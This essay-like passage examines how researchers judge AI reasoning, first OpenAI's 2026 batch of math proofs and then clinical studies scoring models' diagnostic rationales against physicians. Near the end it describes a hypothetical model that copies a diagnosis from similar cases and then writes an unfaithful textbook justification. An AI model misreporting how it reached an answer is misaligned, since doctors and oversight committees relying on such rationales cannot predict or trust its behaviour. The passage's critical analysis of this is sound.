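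OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI provided prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. They object that OpenAI "spuriously" calls these summaries reasoning traces.

The prompts are an improvement for those ten, because a reader can check whether OpenAI had pointed the model towards an answer. The summaries have the same weakness as the one from May. The ten are also less than 3% of the 372, and they may not be typical of how the model works unless somebody picked them at random. The release gives a rough count of failures, which Wood had found missing in May, but a count doesn't show what the model tried on the other 3,600 or so problems.

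Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 October results, so such models must be good at more than hunting for counterexamples. Gowers had expected that AI would soon produce solutions that are harder to explain away.

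The other comment is about the model's patience. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which is not long for a mathematician. But Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the model used between one million and 20 million tokens, far more than a person could write in that time. The model may therefore be more patient than people or only faster, depending on whether one measures patience in attempts or in hours.

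One of the October papers proves a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had expected a proof of something this strong "without also getting RH," meaning the full hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. As with the unit distance proof, mathematicians recognised the methods but had not expected anyone to reach the result that way.

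## Clinicians who rate AI diagnostic reasoning

Senior clinicians grade the written reasoning of trainees, and researchers now apply similar marking schemes to AI, sometimes with raters who don't know whose work they are reading. These scores are easier to compare than the free-form comments mathematicians made on the unit distance proof. But most of the scores measure the quality of the written reasoning, which can be good without resembling a clinician's thinking or recording what the model did.

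### What earns a high score

R-IDEA is a ten-point scale for the reasoning in a clinical note. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* lists its four parts: a summary that interprets the patient's problem, a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain it), an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and a justification for the alternatives. It is normally used to score notes by doctors in training, such as the hospital admission notes in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*.

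Suppose two clinicians see the same feverish 72-year-old and both recognise sepsis at a glance. One writes, "Looks septic, start antibiotics." The other writes a summary, names pneumonia, a urinary infection and a drug reaction as possible causes of the fever, and lists the findings for and against each. The second note would score near the top and the first near the bottom, even though both clinicians reached the diagnosis in the same way. That's reasonable for a scale meant to teach people to write notes their colleagues can follow.

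Another method is to mark the errors in the reasoning. This favors short, cautious rationales over long ones that make definite claims, because they leave less room for mistakes. Some researchers also sort the errors by type. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports circular logic, overthinking and missing diagnoses among R1's errors. R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro but got fewer open-ended questions right (80.9% versus 88.9%).

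A third method compares the model's reasoning with the reasoning in a published case, often by counting how many of the published reasons the model also gives. This comes closer to measuring how closely the model reasons like a clinician. But the published reasoning is the clinician's own account, written for readers, and the writer of a case report usually knows how the case turned out.

Some studies ask clinicians to rate the AI's reasoning overall. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a 2026 pilot on low-back pain, the median ratings for the reasoning of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were all 8 ("competent") or 9 ("proficient"). Such ratings show that the raters were satisfied with the reasoning, but not why. Unlike the script concordance test, none of these methods changes a fact in the case to see whether the model's judgement changes.

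### Two studies from 2024

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, asked GPT-4 to imitate several styles of clinical reasoning. Each prompt included two worked examples. One was about an 80-year-old woman who became breathless and drowsy after hip surgery and had tiny bleeding spots on her chest. In the differential-diagnosis style, the example listed six possible causes and used the spots to settle on a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks blood vessels. In the Bayesian style, it started with a 0.05% probability of a fat embolism, then raised it to 5% because of the spots, to 10% because of the drowsiness, and finally to 60% because of the surgery.

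GPT-4 then answered 498 exam questions in each style. It was right 72% of the time in the Bayesian style and 77% or 78% in the other three clinical styles, compared with 76% when it simply reasoned step by step. None of the differences from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. A clinician who recognised their own way of thinking in the Bayesian answers would have been recognising a style the researchers had asked for.

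Savage and colleagues offered three explanations for the similar scores. GPT-4 might work so differently from people that clinical strategies don't help it, it might choose an answer first and then write the explanation in whatever format the prompt requests, or the questions might contain too little information for any strategy to do better. They couldn't tell which was right, but they still concluded that GPT-4 "cannot apply clinical reasoning like a human," and then that it can imitate "the same cognitive processes as physicians." The experiment shows that GPT-4 can write in the style of these strategies without losing much accuracy, which doesn't support either claim about how it reasons.

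Their error marking is more useful. Two physicians from the team checked 100 of the differential-diagnosis rationales for false statements and bad logic, without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They found bad logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones, so the quality of a rationale was some indication of whether the answer was right.

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors behind GPT-4V's correct answers. The researchers gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each quiz, the model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason to one of the listed answers. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, marked every part as correct,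 partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference books. But 35.5% of its right answers had a flaw in at least one part of the rationale. The image description was flawed most often, in 27.2% of the right answers. If a model misdescribes a picture and still names the disease, it may have worked from the text of the question, or the mistake may not have mattered. Some mistakes were trivial, as when GPT-4V counted three CT images where there were two.

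The physicians had the official answer and explanation, which helped them spot misread images but may also have made them too harsh on legitimate arguments that differed from the official one. Only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When second raters marked the 34 internal medicine questions, Cohen's kappa was between 0.47 and 0.70, which is moderate to good agreement. The AI's rationales were flawed in a third of its correct answers, but Jin and colleagues didn't mark the physicians' own rationales, so it's unclear whether doctors would do better.

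### Higher marks than the doctors

*Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of medical language models, noted a surprising lack of studies of how they reason, as opposed to how often they are right. The most prominent study since then is by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model*, published in *Science*. It tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken. For one experiment they used 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme, each presented in four stages, and scored the model's write-up at each stage with R-IDEA:

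| Writer | Perfect R-IDEA scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (98%) |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) |

Two physicians on the research team scored o1-preview's answers. The other scores came from an earlier study, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), so the raters had no human answers to score alongside the model's and almost certainly knew the source. They agreed on 79 of the 80 answers, with a kappa of 0.89. That kappa is fragile because it depends on the two or three answers to which either rater gave less than full marks.

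These results are good evidence that o1-preview wrote thorough clinical reasoning, but no evidence that it reasoned like an attending physician. If anything, the scores suggest a difference, since attending physicians earned full marks only about a third of the time. Experienced doctors may not write down steps that seem obvious to them, or may not take those steps at all. The prompt also asked o1-preview for a statement of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and reasons for them, which is close to what R-IDEA scores.

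The high marks also did not come with a clear gain in safety. In 18 of the cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first write-up. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. A real difference could have gone undetected with so few cases, but writing a complete account is clearly a different skill from catching a dangerous disease.

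A second experiment, on 76 real emergency patients, did hide the source of each diagnosis from the raters. Two attending physicians, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each proposed diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. Software reduced every answer to a list of up to five diagnoses and spelled out the abbreviations. Two other physicians, who had already established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, scored the lists. At triage, o1 had the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two attending physicians. The raters gave the same score to 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51).

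Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful because the raters mostly answered "can't tell" when asked to guess the source. That's broadly fair, though one rater correctly identified the source of 15.2% of the lists and declined to guess on 83.6%, so more than nine in ten of that rater's guesses were correct. The larger problem is that the blinding removed the reasoning, so the raters saw only conclusions, as in the blinded test of MYCIN. The other experiment showed raters the reasoning but didn't hide its source.

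The team's claims became more modest over time. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024), credited the model with "superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities." The *Science* paper does not use the word "superhuman" and reports the R-IDEA scores under the accurate heading "Presentation of reasoning." Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, described the study to Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026) as a validation of the models' diagnostic performance, which is what the emergency-room data support.

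### Reasons in common with a case report

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, measured likeness more directly. They collected 14,489 published case reports and had a language model extract the authors' reasons for the diagnosis. On 897 test cases, another model then checked which of those reasons appeared in the trace of the model under test. With $R_i$ for the reasons in report $i$ and $T_i$ for those in the trace, the score for a case is:

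$$c_i = \frac{|R_i \cap T_i|}{|R_i|}$$

In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The case report gave three reasons for diagnosing schizophrenia: there was no sign that the copper disorder had returned, the transplant drug hadn't caused the psychosis, and neither had another illness or substance use. A small Llama model's answer included only the first reason, for a score of 1/3, and attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After Wu and colleagues trained the model on reasoning from other case reports, its answer included all three reasons and the right diagnosis.

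DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64%. Wu and colleagues took this to show that even the best models are limited in their "ability to reason like clinicians." That overstates the models' limits, whereas most claims about medical AI overstate its abilities. A model may weigh a reason without writing it down, as clinicians do. The scoring also doesn't penalize reasons the clinicians didn't give, so a trace that mentioned everything would score 100%. Wu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because case reports don't list every reason either. They couldn't score o3, which made the most correct diagnoses, because OpenAI doesn't release its full traces.

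Training raised the scores of three small models by an average of 41% in relative terms, and their diagnostic accuracy by 29%. The gain in accuracy suggests that training changed more than the models' wording. But once a model has been trained to write the reasons given in case reports, finding those reasons in its trace is weaker evidence that it used them.

### CaBot under review

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, made the boldest claim about the reasoning process and ran the test closest to an expert review. Their system, CaBot, writes discussions like those NEJM has published since 1923, in which an expert works through a difficult case for colleagues. For the review, CaBot ran on o3. It found two similar published cases, used the experts' discussions of them as style examples, and searched about 1.6 million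 abstracts for evidence.

Five internal medicine physicians read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and tried to tell which was which. They labelled 16 of the 62 texts correctly (26%). For 22 of the cases, they also rated both texts for overall quality, justification, citations and how engaging they were for learners, and CaBot's texts scored higher on all four.

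The physicians apparently noticed a difference between CaBot's text and the expert's but mistook which was which, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they were "unable to distinguish" the two. People who can't distinguish two things are right about half the time. If the two labels in each pair were either both right or both wrong, the physicians were right on about 8 of the 31 pairs, and guessers would do that badly less than 1% of the time. One physician credited CaBot with "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the expert's text. With only five readers, one or two people's mistaken idea of how AI writes could account for much of this result.

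The physicians' task did not test Buckley and colleagues' claim that CaBot emulates "the actual reasoning process of an expert diagnostician." The physicians judged only who had written each text, and nobody had chosen the cases to separate rival reasoning strategies. None of the physicians solved the cases first, so they had no fresh record of their own reasoning to compare with CaBot's. They also read finished articles. The prompts told CaBot to copy the experts' style and discouraged bullet points and concluding sections, and the developers refined the system on nine other cases until it resembled an expert more closely. The results do support another statement in the paper, that CaBot can emulate "the style and structure" of expert reasoning.

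The experts' side of the comparison has a similar weakness. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that these conferences demonstrate an idealised process rather than real-life diagnosis. A perfect match would therefore show that CaBot matches how experts present a case to colleagues, which Paul Johnson would have called reconstructed reasoning.

The two discussions in a pair could also reach different diagnoses, so a physician might have preferred one because its answer looked right. Buckley and colleagues don't say whether the physicians were told the final diagnosis. Since NEJM had already published every case, some may have remembered the diagnosis anyway.

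The most serious gap is the lack of foils. The easiest to produce would have been a discussion that the same model wrote in the same style after being told the diagnosis. For another, o3 could have turned the ranked list from an older statistical diagnosis program into an expert's prose.

Without foils, the data give a likelihood ratio only for authorship. Physicians called about 26% of the experts' texts human and about 74% of CaBot's, counting the one case marked "unsure" as a mistake:

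$$\frac{P(\text{called human} \mid \text{expert wrote it})}{P(\text{called human} \mid \text{CaBot wrote it})} \approx \frac{0.26}{0.74} \approx 0.35$$

In this study, a verdict of "human" should have lowered a reader's belief that a human wrote the text from 50% to 26%. For process alignment, the experts' texts can stand in for matching reasoning, which makes the numerator of the likelihood ratio 0.26. The denominator is how often physicians would call a foil human, which nobody measured. The ratio would be above 1 only if that rate were below 26%. A hospital that wants to know whether CaBot reasons like its doctors should treat the ratio as 1 and leave its belief unchanged.

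### An argument the doctor can check

Many medical researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 analysis of DeepSeek R1, assumes that evaluating the model's reasoning text will show whether its reasoning aligns with that of medical experts. In the Oxford survey by Barez and colleagues, 38% of medical papers (16 of 42) treated written reasoning this way, compared with about 24% of all papers. They had GPT-4o classify each paper from the passages most relevant to the question, and its classifications matched their own on 83% of the 100 papers they checked by hand. With only 42 medical papers, the true share could plausibly be between 25% and 53%, so the practice may be no more common in medicine than in other fields.

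Clinicians can reasonably reply that they don't need to know how the model reached a diagnosis if it gives them an argument they can check. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but it can still help the doctor verify the diagnosis. Doctors treat one another this way too. A consultant who recognises a rash at once and then points out its features gives a colleague something to examine, regardless of how the consultant recognised it.

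The error marking by Savage and colleagues suggests how useful such checking is. GPT-4 was right on 78% of questions in the differential-diagnosis style. If a physician found bad logic in a rationale, the chance that the answer was right would fall to about 50%, and finding none would raise it to about 89%. The likelihood ratio here comes from measured rates and concerns what the doctor most wants to know, whether the answer is right, and it doesn't require the rationale to be faithful.

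This is enough when the doctor can verify each step at the time. If a model's case for septic shock is a blood pressure of 84/50 despite fluids and a high lactate, the doctor can read both values in the chart and knows what they imply. But a diagnosis can be wrong even if every statement in its favour is true, so the doctor also has to look for what is missing from the argument, such as a second disease that fits the same findings. In one of the quizzes used by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4V chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for excluding a similar eye condition with a very different cause.

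Checking GPT-4V's rationales also takes skill. Across the nine specialties in that study, physicians who answered more of the quizzes correctly also found more flaws in them. The doctors who most need GPT-4V's help may therefore be the least able to check its reasoning.

Even capable doctors may not make good use of an argument they could check. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with results from two earlier experiments. On diagnostic cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. On decisions about treatment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, close to GPT-4's own 42% and above the 34% of physicians without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested that doctors may unconsciously defer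 to the AI. The treatment scores fit that explanation, but doctors who deferred on the diagnostic cases would have scored much closer to 92%.

Sound rationales are not enough when someone uses them to predict what the model will do with patients nobody has checked. Suppose a hospital reads 50 sound arguments about sepsis, all of which start from two signs of inflammation and mention age last. It concludes that the model won't raise the alarm over age alone, and lets it screen patients overnight without review. Each argument may have been a good reason to treat that patient. But if the model actually combines age and signs into one score, it may alert the night team to elderly patients with a single mild sign, or miss a young patient with two. A model that copies from similar cases is riskier still, because its textbook explanations don't show what it will do with a patient unlike any in its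 training data.

A model's rationale can therefore be good enough for a doctor who can check its steps at the bedside but inadequate for a committee deciding whether the model may work unsupervised. The committee needs error rates on patients like those the model will see, and results from tests that change the facts of a case. A doctor who has no time to check the steps, as often happens at triage, needs the same evidence.
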